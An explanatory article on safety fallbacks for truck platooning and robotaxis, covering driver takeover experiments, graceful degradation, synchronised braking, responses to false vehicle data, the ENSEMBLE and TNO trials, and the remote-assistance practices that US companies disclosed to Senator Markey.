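Fifty people drove in a simulator on a moving platform. Their vehicle followed 10 m behind an automated lead vehicle at 80 km/h. They could take over at any time to avoid a crash or increase the distance. At an unpredictable moment, the lead vehicle braked and the platooning connection ended, so the participants had to brake for themselves. Each person faced three strengths of braking with a display and three without it. The researchers analysed 293 of the 300 trials.

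| Leader's braking | Interventions per trial before braking, with display | Without display | Collisions with display | Without display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.18 | 1.90 | 19 of 49 (39%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 4 m/s² | 1.13 | 1.73 | 21 of 47 (45%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| 6 m/s² | 1.06 | 1.74 | 16 of 49 (33%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

Participants intervened much less often when they had the display. Hager and colleagues count this as an improvement because each manual correction disturbs the vehicles behind. But collisions were more common with the display at every strength of braking. After adjusting for trial order and differences between participants, the odds of a collision were 1.65 times as high with the display. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, so the difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the display prevented collisions.

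The two results may be connected. Participants took over when they felt too close, so many interventions probably widened the gap to the lead vehicle. Someone who felt reassured by the display and let the vehicle stay 10 m behind would have had less time to react when the lead vehicle braked.

The collision figures also suggest that many participants had dropped back by then. If both cars have equal brakes, a 10 m gap leaves the participant only 0.45 s to start braking when the leader brakes at 6 m/s², yet at least two thirds of the participants avoided a collision in those trials. When the leader brakes at 2 m/s², the same gap leaves 2.6 s or more, but 20% to 39% still crashed. Lack of time alone can't explain those crashes, and some participants may not have realised that they now had to brake.

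The display had no significant effect on response time either, but Hager and colleagues analysed only trials in which the headway was at least 2 s when the leader started to brake. At 80 km/h, that is a gap of at least 44 m, so we can't tell from this result whether the display helps drivers who are still 10 m behind the leader.

Other displays have done better. Hager and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Friedrichs, Ostendorp and Lüdtke in which two displays for truck platooning reduced crashes and helped drivers anticipate hazards. They caution that the simulator had no realistic motion or sound, so participants may have felt less urgency than they would on a real road.

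A status display mainly helps with the first of the six conditions for a rescue, because it makes a lost connection visible. The driver still has to look at the display and understand it. The display doesn't give the driver more time to respond, and it won't show a fault that the system has failed to detect.

### Seeing past the trailer

A screen on the back of the lead truck can show the road ahead to the driver behind. Samsung built a prototype for ordinary traffic, and TNO simulated the idea for a platoon. In the trial where 10 drivers followed an ordinary truck, another 12 followed one with a screen.

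The drivers with a screen spent 73% of the time looking through the windscreen, compared with 62% for the other group. Their average look ahead lasted 8.3 s, against 3.7 s for the other group. Some of those looks would have been at the screen, but this was probably useful because it showed the traffic ahead.

Then an alarm sounded and the system handed back control. The leader swerved out of the lane, leaving a stationary vehicle 200 m ahead of where the warning had started. All the drivers avoided it. Drivers with the screen took an average of 2.9 s to respond, compared with 2.7 s for those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among drivers who braked, those with the screen braked more gently, with an average peak deceleration of 5.3 m/s² instead of 6.1 m/s². Zhang suggests that the screen may have let them see the obstacle before the alarm and prepare a calmer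 response. Gentler braking would help the trucks behind, but so few drivers took part that the result needs repeating.

The screen restores some of the view that the trailer blocks, so it helps drivers see a hazard ahead and understand what is happening. It is much less useful when the driver's own truck fails, because a picture of the road doesn't show that the truck has stopped responding to its leader. The experiment also gave drivers 200 m to deal with a stationary obstacle. If the leader had braked hard, drivers at a headway of 0.3 s would have needed to respond almost immediately, with or without a screen. The screen would be expensive and easy to damage, so Zhang proposes testing a display inside the cab instead.

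### Asking drivers to watch before they have to act

Since nobody can watch closely for hours, a system could prompt people to pay attention only where trouble is likely. Zhang and her co-authors tested such "monitoring requests" in a car simulator in Munich. The car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while people played games on a tablet. Twelve seconds before each pedestrian crossing, the car prompted them to watch the road. If it then detected pedestrians, it issued a take-over request five seconds before the crossing. For comparison, the same people also drove with a system that issued only the take-over request.

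The results from 38 people were encouraging. Drivers who had received a monitoring request were already looking at the road when the take-over request came in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without one. On average, they put a hand on the wheel shortly before the take-over request instead of 2.6 s after it. They started to brake after 1.86 s instead of 2.30 s. Braking fully for those 0.44 s would slow the car by about 13 km/h. Drivers braked unnecessarily because of a monitoring request only once at 114 empty crossings, and 31 of the 38 people preferred the system with monitoring requests.

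On the final drive, the researchers tested what would happen if the system failed to detect pedestrians. Drivers received a monitoring request at a crossing, but no take-over request when two pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit them. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and they later said they had been relying on the take-over request. The others braked after 2.37 s on average, compared with 1.82 s the previous time pedestrians had crossed. The earlier trials had probably taught people to respond to the request instead of to the pedestrians.

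Repeated monitoring requests may also lose their effect when no take-over follows. People who had received two such requests without a take-over seemed to prepare less for the third. Only three of six moved their hands into a better position, and none of four moved a foot closer to the pedals. Everyone who had just had to take over twice prepared both hands and feet. These groups are tiny, but the pattern matches older experiments by Breznitz, in which people did less to protect themselves after being warned of electric shocks that were then cancelled. In the Munich experiment, pedestrians appeared at two of five crossings, but on a motorway a far smaller share of requests would be followed by a real problem.

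Monitoring requests get drivers to look at the road and move their hands closer to the controls. A platoon could issue them before a busy junction where cars are likely to cut in, but not before a sudden fault. But the three crashes show that a driver can see a hazard with hands on the wheel and still not choose to act.

### Cameras, second operators and practice

A camera can continuously check whether a supervisor is paying attention. The idea is older than automated cars. Bainbridge mentions a 1981 suggestion that computers could track operators' eyes to make sure they were checking the right instruments. Many of today's hands-free Level 2 systems use a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

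The Tempe timeline roughly shows how fast such a system has to be. The operator looked down about 6 s before impact, and she needed a little under 3 s to notice Herzberg and stop. If a camera had triggered an alarm 2 s after she looked away, she would have had about 4 s left, which was probably enough. An alarm after 4 s would have left her only about 2 s, too little to stop, although she could still have braked and reduced the impact.

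No such setting would work at a 10 m gap. The drivers behind the ordinary truck in the TNO experiment looked at their left mirror for an average of 1 s at a time, which is a normal part of safe driving but more than twice the time available if the leader brakes hard.

A camera also measures only where a driver is looking. It could have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, but it would have detected no problem with the three drivers who hit the pedestrians in Munich. It helps drivers perceive a hazard, but it can't make them understand it or act. Someone has to use the recordings too, which Uber rarely did.

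Uber's other remedy was a second operator. If each operator caught 80% of faults and they failed independently, together they would miss only 4%. In practice, each may relax because the other is there, and both may miss the same silent failure. Two people can also share the work, with one watching the road while the other deals with the screen. A second operator makes sense in a test car, where the company is paying for safety and data. But a freight company is unlikely to put two drivers in each cab if it hopes platooning will reduce its need for drivers.

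Training can help supervisors choose the right action and carry it out, which a camera can't do. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Practising fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator. A truck driver could practise braking at a short gap and recognising faults that trigger no alarm. In Munich, people started to brake about a quarter of a second sooner at their second take-over than at their first.

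Drivers can also learn the wrong lesson from practice, as the Munich drivers apparently did when they learned to wait for a request. A training programme would need to include silent failures, so that drivers learn to respond to the road itself. Bainbridge warned against creating artificial failures during real work, because operators would then stop trusting the system. She also noted that a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so people need general strategies as well as drilled responses.

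Training doesn't prevent attention from fading either. The operator in the Tempe crash watched her phone even though she knew what her job was, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice in normal work. She thought that well-practised responses could give operators more time in moderately fast failures. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She argued that engineers should not build the system if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

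## What can the vehicles do before, or instead of, handing over?

A platoon needs the reliable automatic response that Bainbridge called for, partly because a sudden handover can endanger people other than the driver who takes over. If that driver brakes late and hard, each truck behind has to brake in turn.

### How braking grows along the line

Suppose four trucks follow a leader at 80 km/h with gaps of 10 m, and all their drivers have just taken over. The leader slows gently, at 2 m/s². Each driver starts to brake 1.5 s after the truck ahead does. By the braking formula used earlier, the first driver has to brake at 2.6 m/s² to avoid a collision, the second at 3.6 m/s² and the third at 6.2 m/s², so the third truck crashes if the trucks can brake at no more than 6 m/s².

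None of these drivers was especially slow to react. Each braked harder than the driver ahead to make up for starting late, until one needed to brake harder than the car could. With an automatic system that responded within 0.1 s, every car in the line could brake at barely more than 2 m/s² or less.

A platoon is string stable if a disturbance shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Let $G$ be the largest change in one truck's speed divided by the largest change in the speed of the truck ahead. After $n$ trucks, a disturbance of size $d$ has become

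$$d_n = G^n d.$$

If $G$ is 1.1, a 5 km/h dip in the leader's speed grows to about 12 km/h nine trucks further back. If $G$ is 0.9, it shrinks to about 2 km/h. $G$ also depends on how quickly the speed changes, so a string-stable platoon needs a $G$ of 1 or less for both slow and fast changes.

Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann point out in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* that string stability comes from the controller. A platoon can therefore lose it when the drivers take over. In *The Disbanding Attack*, Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation of 20 ten-vehicle platoons. Handing the front platoon to its drivers disturbed the others so much that they needed ten minutes to recover their normal speed and spacing.

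### TNO's virtual tow bar

One way to make a handover safer is to widen the gap first. Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema, in *Transition of Control*, tested this with TNO's "virtual tow bar", which steers a vehicle and controls its speed at a headway of 0.2 to 0.3 s. At 100 km/h, that is a gap of 6 to 8 m. The designers ruled out the driver as a backup at such a short distance, for system failures and for any other emergency. When the driver wants to resume driving, the system returns control in stages:

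1. The driver presses a button or touches the brake pedal.
2. The system keeps driving while it widens the gap to a safe distance, over 10 or 15 s.
3. In one version, it then counts down 5 s.
4. A sound tells the driver to take over, and the system hands back steering and speed together.

Touching the brake pedal only starts this procedure, so the driver doesn't take control at once. This prevents a nervous tap from putting the driver in charge 6 m behind another vehicle, but it also delays a driver who has spotted a fault.

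Sixteen people tried the tow bar in a car simulator on a moving platform, behind a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h. On the last drive, the vehicle ahead braked soon after the driver regained control, at 2 m/s² for 1.5 s and then at 5 m/s² for 2 s. Participants appeared to react more slowly than they had to the same braking during an ordinary drive, although they were following at similar distances. They also turned the steering wheel through a wider range in the first 3 s after the handover than they had at the same place when driving normally. They may have lost their feel for the car or been checking whether they had control.

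Willemsen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small for firm conclusions. The ordinary drive always came first and the braking test with the tow bar always came last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The reaction times exclude two participants who did not brake for the vehicle ahead, and the steering analysis excludes a run in which the driver lost control at the handover.

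Even so, a wider gap apparently did not make people fully ready to drive. The researchers suggest making automatic emergency braking more sensitive for a short time after a handover, though this would cause more false alarms.

Every handover in the experiment was planned, and nothing failed. The procedure would suit a platoon approaching its exit, but it takes 10 to 20 s and the automation has to work throughout. A sudden fault may disable the part that widens the gap.

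### Stepping down instead of switching off

A vehicle that loses some of its data can often keep driving with what remains. Engineers call a stepwise retreat of this kind graceful degradation. For a truck using CACC, the steps could be:

1. **CACC with radio data.** The truck receives the acceleration of the truck ahead by radio and can keep a short gap.
2. **CACC with estimated data.** The messages stop or arrive too late, so the truck estimates that acceleration from its own sensors.
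3. **ACC with a longer gap.** The truck relies on measured distance and speed alone.
4. **A stop.** The truck can no longer drive safely and brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is less likely.

The second step, which Ploeg and colleagues call "degraded CACC", keeps the vehicle from dropping straight to ACC whenever the radio link becomes unreliable. But an estimate can't fully replace a message, because the message arrives before a sensor can detect any slowing.

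Most radio outages are brief, so Hasan and colleagues grade the connection as good, fair or poor rather than just working or failed. Each vehicle uses this grade to choose its own controller and following distance. The last truck in a platoon, which is farthest from the leader and may receive its messages poorly, can drop back while the others stay close. Segata and colleagues, whom they cite, proposed giving each vehicle three kinds of link (short-range radio, visible light and the mobile network) and switching controllers as links fail or recover.

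Dropping to ACC requires a longer gap, and opening it takes time. If the truck slows at a rate $a$ until it is driving $u$ slower than the truck ahead, and later regains its speed at the same rate, then widening the gap by $\Delta g$ takes

$$T = \frac{\Delta g}{u} + \frac{u}{a}.$$

A truck following at 80 km/h needs 13.5 s to widen its gap from 10 m to 33 m if it drives at most 2 m/s slower than the leader and changes speed at 1 m/s². If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² just as the manoeuvre begins, the truck's driver has 0.45 s to respond. If the leader brakes 5 s later, the driver has about 1.2 s, because the gap has grown to 18 m and the truck is already moving more slowly than the leader. Once the manoeuvre is complete, the driver has 1.5 s.

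The driver is still a poor fallback for most of the manoeuvre, so automatic braking has to protect the truck. It can act on the leader's braking command if the radio still works, or on radar if it doesn't.

A longer platoon has a further problem, because every follower has to drop back from a truck that is itself dropping back. If three followers open their gaps together, the last one has to slow to 58 km/h on a motorway, about 6 m/s slower than the leader. If they do so one after another, the manoeuvre takes about 40 s.

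### Braking together

A radio outage and an obstacle on the road can occur at the same time, but Hasan and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden argue that engineers usually treat them separately. Their truck platoon must be able to make an emergency stop from any degraded mode, and the leader must stop before the obstacle without the trucks behind running into one another.

In the simplest form of synchronised braking, the lead truck sends a message that it will brake and waits until the followers should have received it. All the trucks then brake at once. This removes the delay between trucks, but the leader keeps moving towards any obstacle while it waits. At ten messages a second, allowing for three attempts to send the message takes about 0.3 s, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 6.7 m. If the leader could only just have stopped in time by braking immediately at 6 m/s²,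 it would instead hit the obstacle at 9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

The Mälardalen strategy, called Enhanced Synchronized Braking, adapts to the quality of the radio link and uses the hardest braking the link allows. The researchers simulated it with varying radio delays, short gaps, high speeds and strong braking. They report that, together with their method for graceful degradation, it kept the platoon fault-tolerant during radio outages. Because these results come from simulation, they are limited evidence of how well real trucks with unequal loads and worn brakes would brake in sync.

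### Removing a vehicle or dissolving the platoon

Stepping down works well when data is missing. When a vehicle sends false data, the others have to stop relying on it. They can either remove that vehicle from the platoon or break up the platoon.

*PRIME*, by Kalogiannis, Hartmann and Papadimitratos, proposes moving a suspect vehicle to the back of the line, where no other member follows it. When a vehicle detects false data from another member, it reports that suspect to the leader, which orders the suspect out of the line. The vehicle ahead of the suspect uses its rear sensor to confirm that the suspect has left. The accuser must then leave too and rejoin at the back before the suspect may rejoin behind it. Losing its place gives the accuser a reason not to make false reports.

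The researchers simulated a platoon of seven vehicles on a straight two-lane motorway at 80, 100 and 120 km/h, with four types of controller and nine kinds of false data. They examined collisions under a controller that kept 5 m gaps. Without a countermeasure, gradually changing false data and constant speed errors both caused collisions. Starting the procedure in less than 750 ms prevented all of these collisions, while starting it later only made them less severe. The accusing vehicle was back in the platoon within 40 s.

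No driver could detect a false message and report it in 750 ms. But the procedure requires a vehicle that may have faulty sensors to change lanes, which could be dangerous in traffic. If that vehicle does not comply, it stays where it is. If the leader is at fault, it can ignore the report, and the platoon then has to dissolve or find a new leader.

In *Physics Joins AI*, Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues have the vehicles dissolve the platoon instead. When a vehicle detects false data from another member, it warns the rest. The followers switch to radar, widen their gaps and change to adaptive cruise control (ACC) once they are far enough apart. In one example with four vehicles at about 100 km/h, the leader kept reporting the same position. The three followers widened their gaps from about 15 m to about 35 m in roughly 23 s, even though the leader's speed rose and fell throughout.

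The researchers tested eight kinds of false data in Plexe, a platooning simulator, and ran each experiment 100 times. Surrounding the platoon with nine other vehicles in some runs made no obvious difference.

| False data | Collisions without the procedure | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen position, random position, or frozen position with zero speed | In every run | None |
| Position with an error added, random speed, or speed with an error added | None | None |
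| Old messages copied from other vehicles (two kinds) | In some runs | In fewer runs |

The detector usually caught the fault at the first wrong message, in about 0.1 s, and took at most about 0.5 s. It sometimes missed copied messages because they had once been true. The middle row shows that a procedure can look perfect against errors that were harmless anyway, at least with the controller used here.

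Dissolving a platoon doesn't require the suspect vehicle to cooperate, but it ends the fuel savings for everyone, even after a false alarm. Kalogiannis and colleagues add that an attacker could exploit this response to break up platoons at will. Removing one vehicle preserves most of the platoon but requires two lane changes. For a heavy truck in dense traffic, dissolving the platoon seems safer.

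### A long gap or a machine as the fallback

ENSEMBLE, the European truck makers' project, had to choose between relying on the driver and relying on the vehicles. Its early review, *Requirements Review from EU projects* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2018), concluded that a platooning system "cannot rely on the driver as fall back" because the short gap limits the driver's view and time to react. The project nevertheless began with a design that kept drivers responsible at a gap of 0.8 s, but dropped it after the safety analysis. *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues, 2022) analysed the two designs that replaced it.

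| | Platooning Support Function | Platooning Autonomous Function |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest headway | About 1.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Driver in a following truck | Responsible for driving | Not responsible, and may be absent |
| Response to a fault | Driver intervenes | Truck copes by itself and, if necessary, enters a safe state |
| Hazards in the safety analysis | 5 | 22 |
| Status | Driven on public roads | Design only |

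The final specification by Willemsen and colleagues limits the support function's automatic braking to 3.5 m/s². Suppose the leader brakes at 6 m/s² from 80 km/h, with the follower 33 m behind. If the follower's system starts braking at its limit after 0.2 s, the follower needs half a metre more than it has to stop, and hits the leader at about 2 m/s. Its driver has more than 5 s to prevent this by braking at 6 m/s². If the system fails silently and doesn't brake at all, the driver has only 1.5 s.

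A long gap therefore gives the driver a realistic chance if the automation does part of its job, but only a slim one if it does nothing. In bad weather or on slopes, the driver also has to lengthen the gap or leave the platoon. The website Connected Automated Driving explains that the radio is still useful at this distance because it can damp braking waves along the platoon.

The autonomous function removes the driver's reaction time from the problem, but the trucks then have to handle every fault themselves. The longer list of hazards gives an idea of how much that involves. It includes lost or false path data, unwanted steering and a lead truck that leaves the platoon unexpectedly. (The count reflects how the analysts divided up the hazards, so it doesn't mean that this design is four times as dangerous.)

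The trucks that follow the leader in a platoon might also be unable to drive safely on their own. ENSEMBLE designed them to follow a leader between freight hubs on selected motorways, so if a car cuts in and splits the platoon, a driverless truck could lose the guidance it needs. The specification lists a parking area, the hard shoulder and the traffic lane as places to stop. Stopping in a live lane protects the truck from its own fault but obstructs the traffic behind it.

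The support function was the sensible choice for trucks that had to drive on public roads in 2021, because it allows for a human's delay. But it gives up the short gaps that make platooning attractive. A platoon with 0.3 s gaps needs the machine fallback, which ENSEMBLE did not build.

### Twenty days between Venlo and Rotterdam

TNO tested the long-gap approach in ordinary traffic on Dutch motorways over 20 days between June and September 2022 (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023, *Final evaluation report on vehicle data*). Two loaded DAF trucks each drove about 5,300 km, some of it manually, some with ACC at headways of 1.5 and 2.0 s, and some with CACC at 1.0 and 1.5 s.

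The trucks had a working form of graceful degradation. When a car cut in, the trailing truck's radar showed a much shorter gap than the positions sent by radio implied, so the system switched from CACC to ACC and the truck began to drop back. In one recorded case, the cut-in reduced the headway from 1.0 s to 0.55 s. Seven seconds later, the headway had grown only to 0.9 s, compared with ACC's 1.5 s target.

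The system also checked whether the driver was attentive by playing a sound every two to four minutes that prompted them to press the accelerator briefly. If the driver did not respond within 5 s, the system switched from CACC to ACC with a longer gap, without first requiring the driver to take over.

Hogema and colleagues report no safety problems or near misses, but the logbooks include two "rather critical" situations. In one, both truck drivers had to brake hard manually for traffic ahead, and in the other, a vehicle cut in from the right. CACC switched itself off at least ten times because of radio or positioning errors. A few times, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead and a driver had to take over, though none of these cases was critical.

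Twice, a truck braked for a vehicle that wasn't there. In one case, it slowed from 80 to about 75 km/h before the driver pressed the accelerator, roughly 2 s after the braking began. The fault was easy for a human to correct because the braking was mild and nothing nearby required a faster response.

The trial also measured how speed changes passed between the trucks. When the leader had a clear road, the trailing truck's speed had an average standard deviation of 0.33 km/h. When the leader was following another vehicle, this rose to 0.57 km/h. These variations are small, but with CACC they were enough to increase the trailing truck's energy use instead of reducing it. Two trucks are too few to show whether the variations would keep growing in a longer platoon.

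The clean record is very weak evidence about rare faults. If nothing goes wrong in $n$ kilometres, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is about $3/n$ per kilometre. For 5,300 km, that is about one incident every 1,800 km. At that rate, a truck that drives 100,000 km a year would have more than 50 incidents a year. Ruling out a rate higher than one per million kilometres, at the same confidence, would take 3 million kilometres without an incident, or about 31 years of driving every day at the trial's pace.

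Those figures overstate the system's performance, because the distance includes manual driving and the drivers were far from typical. Four specially trained safety drivers monitored the trucks continuously, an operator rode in the trailing truck, and everyone shared a voice channel to warn of nearby traffic. The drivers drove only in daylight and good weather, and switched off CACC before tunnels. They overrode the system at least ten times to let other vehicles merge, and at least ten times to brake for slow traffic. The trial showed that attentive professionals can operate such a platoon safely at headways of 1 s or more, but it did not test a tired driver, a 10 m gap or a fallback without a human.

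### When the fallback shares the fault

An automatic fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it is meant to replace. The trucks in the TNO trial had a collision warning that used the same sensors as the platooning system, so an object those sensors missed would have triggered neither braking nor a warning. The trucks' automatic collision avoidance was part of the same controller and worked only while ACC or CACC was on. A driver who took manual control therefore lost that protection just when Willemsen, Stuiver and Hogema would have wanted it to be more sensitive.

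A fallback can be much less useful if even a few of the main system's failures also disable it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each system fails to respond in one emergency out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in one emergency out of a million. But if 5% of the main system's failures also disable the fallback, both fail in about one out of 20,000, which is 50 times as often. A second copy of the same software and sensors therefore adds less safety than it seems to, because both copies can fail for the same reason.

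The usual solution is to make the fallback independent, with its own sensor, computer and brake control. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, emergency braking worked far better with its own sensor than with the data that had misled the rest of the system. Similarly, the procedure that Ghiro and colleagues tested works because the false data came by radio and the following vehicles switched to radar. A radar fault would need a different remedy.

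Different sensors can still fail together if something outside the vehicle affects them all. In the TNO trial, CACC seemed to drop out more often beside large barriers along the A16 motorway. Hogema and colleagues suggest that the barriers may have caused false radar reflections, while the drivers had the impression that the radio link was failing there. If both were right, the same stretch of road disturbed both the radar and the radio link, which a designer might have assumed would fail independently.

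An attentive driver is also an independent check, as the trucks that braked for no reason showed. It makes sense to keep that check alongside automatic braking at a headway of 1.5 s, but at 0.3 s a machine has to provide the independent check.

A second set of brake controls can protect against a failed computer or valve, but both sets depend on the same tyres and road. If the follower can't brake as hard as the leader, a second computer won't make it brake any harder.

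## Can a remote supervisor be the fallback?

A remote supervisor might be able to help a truck with no driver in the cab. Robotaxi companies already employ people to help remotely. Each person supports many cars, which costs far less than putting a driver in every car. Whether a remote supervisor can be the fallback depends on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous and on what the vehicle does until help arrives.

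### Advice and control

In February and March 2026, seven American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Nearly all of the work is remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle's software but doesn't drive. A session usually goes like this:

1. The software detects a situation that it can't resolve with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
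2. The vehicle keeps driving, slows down or stops while it waits.
3. An assistant looks at the camera pictures, then answers a question, approves the software's plan or suggests another path.
4. The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.

In remote driving, a person watches live video and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes from afar. That person has to notice hazards, decide what to do and do it. If the connection fails while the vehicle is moving, nobody is driving, so the vehicle needs another fallback immediately.

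The software initiates remote assistance, so assistance works only for problems that the software detects. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, wrote that its assistants do not watch cars in case something goes wrong. Tesla's operators also wait for requests and connect to a car only when the company's system assigns it to them. This spares operators hours of watching uneventful roads, but it means that nobody is looking for failures the software misses.

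A recall in June 2026 may illustrate the problem. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites several times. If the software didn't recognise a closure, nothing would have triggered a request for remote help.

### What the companies disclosed

The table shows the most that each company's remote staff can do. The delays come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters and on follow-up questions. The delays are one-way, so sending a picture and getting an answer back takes roughly twice as long, plus the time the human needs to think.

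| Company | Most that remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Suggest a path, or direct the car to move or stop | 300 ms to the human, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
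| Waymo | Prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

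That team also has a tool that is Waymo's nearest equivalent to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. According to Waymo's letter, nobody had used this tool outside training.

Tesla lets its operators take direct control of a car, but only as a last resort. The car must be travelling at 2 mph or less when they take over, and they can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. (Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla writes that direct control starts only from a standstill.) The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

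None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Waymo wrote that the software resolves most of its requests by itself before an assistant answers, but without the number of requests we can't tell how much work remains for the humans. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Those are shares of unknown totals, so they don't show how often its cars need help either.

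### Who is responsible for safety?

The companies argue that the vehicle is always responsible for driving, so remote staff are not the fallback. Waymo wrote that its assistants play no part in avoiding collisions because the software brakes and steers by itself. On this view, a late answer from an assistant delays the passengers but doesn't endanger them.

Aurora (2026) makes the same argument for trucks on motorways. Its safety requirements assume that an assistant might fail to respond for any reason, in which case the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the road. Zoox and Nuro also wrote that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Markey's report treats such stops as evidence that the vehicles rely on timely help. A vehicle that can always pull over safely needs that help to continue its journey, but not to avoid a crash.

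Waymo also reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. But that figure reflects the cars' performance with whatever help the assistants gave.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers in some sense, and that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are safe enough together. "Driver" is a stretch for someone who answers a question about a blocked lane, but he seems right that the two should always be judged together, because an assistant who can't brake the car can still give it bad advice.

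All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. As a counterexample, his report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that acted on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was out.

The software can catch some of a remote assistant's mistakes more easily than others. Waymo describes a car that delayed following an assistant's suggested path because its own sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter it. But if the software sends a request because it can't interpret a scene, it may have no independent way to detect a wrong answer.

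### The delay in remote driving

Tesla's 10 mph limit makes more sense once we add up the delays. A camera has to capture the scene, a computer has to compress the video, and the network has to carry it to a screen. The human then has to understand it and respond, and the command has to travel back and take effect. At a speed $v$, the vehicle covers a distance

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{human}} + t_{\text{command}})$$

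before it starts to do what the human wants.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured the delays with an electric Kia. Video took 202 ms on average to get from the scene to the operator's screen, while a signal took only 47 ms to cross the network and return. Most of the video delay therefore came from the camera, video processing and screen, and a faster network would remove little of it.

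Delays were somewhat shorter in other tests. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), most pictures took 150 to 160 ms to reach the screen, and the researchers add about 20 ms for a 5G network. A test in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a private 5G network between two Hungarian cities. The round trip took about 30 ms, or about 120 ms including the software and the car's actuators, which the researchers considered good enough for city speeds.

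Suppose the video and the command together take 0.3 s, and an attentive remote driver takes 1.5 s to respond to a hazard.

| Speed | Distance during the 0.3 s delay | Distance including the driver's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 4 m | 25 m |
| 80 km/h | 7 m | 40 m |

When a remote driver brakes once, the connection delay adds much less to the stopping distance than the driver's own response time does. The delay affects steering more, because a driver constantly makes small corrections and has to see the effect of each one. At 50 km/h, a 0.3 s delay makes each correction about 4 m late, and the driver may make another before the first appears on the screen.

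According to *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), people can generally steer from afar when the video delay is below 100 ms. Above that, their performance gets worse quickly, and steering becomes nearly impossible above 500 ms. Markey's report cites research by Neumeier and colleagues that suggests remote driving can become dangerous at 300 ms. The Kia's 202 ms falls between the 100 ms and 300 ms thresholds.

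Occasional long delays matter more than the average delay. May Mobility's delay is usually at most 140 ms, but its worst case of 500 ms would make remote steering almost impossible. This does not endanger its cars in the same way, because its staff advise the cars and cannot steer them. Advice to pass a parked van on the left, for example, is still correct half a second later if nothing has moved, and the software can check for movement.

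All these figures apply only to a remote driver who was already watching the road. Someone who has just received a request must first connect and work out what is happening. Waymo puts the time from a request to an answer at "a matter of seconds". In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people needed up to 20 s to understand a traffic scene. A car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m in 10 s.

A remote driver could be the fallback for a car at speed only if they watched it continuously. The company would then need one person for every moving car and would lose the savings from having each person supervise several. Remote drivers would also find it as hard to stay alert as drivers in the car do, and they would have a worse view and a longer delay.

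### When many vehicles need help at once

An assistant can support dozens of cars as long as those cars rarely need help at the same time. Waymo doesn't disclose how long a request takes, so suppose for illustration that each one occupies an assistant for 30 s. In an hour, 70 assistants can then handle

$$70 \times \frac{3600}{30} = 8{,}400 \text{ requests},$$

or 2.8 for each of 3,000 vehicles.

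On an ordinary day, that could be plenty. If each vehicle needs help once an hour, at random and independently of the others, an average of 25 assistants are busy. More than 35 would rarely be busy at once, so a vehicle would almost never have to wait for an assistant.

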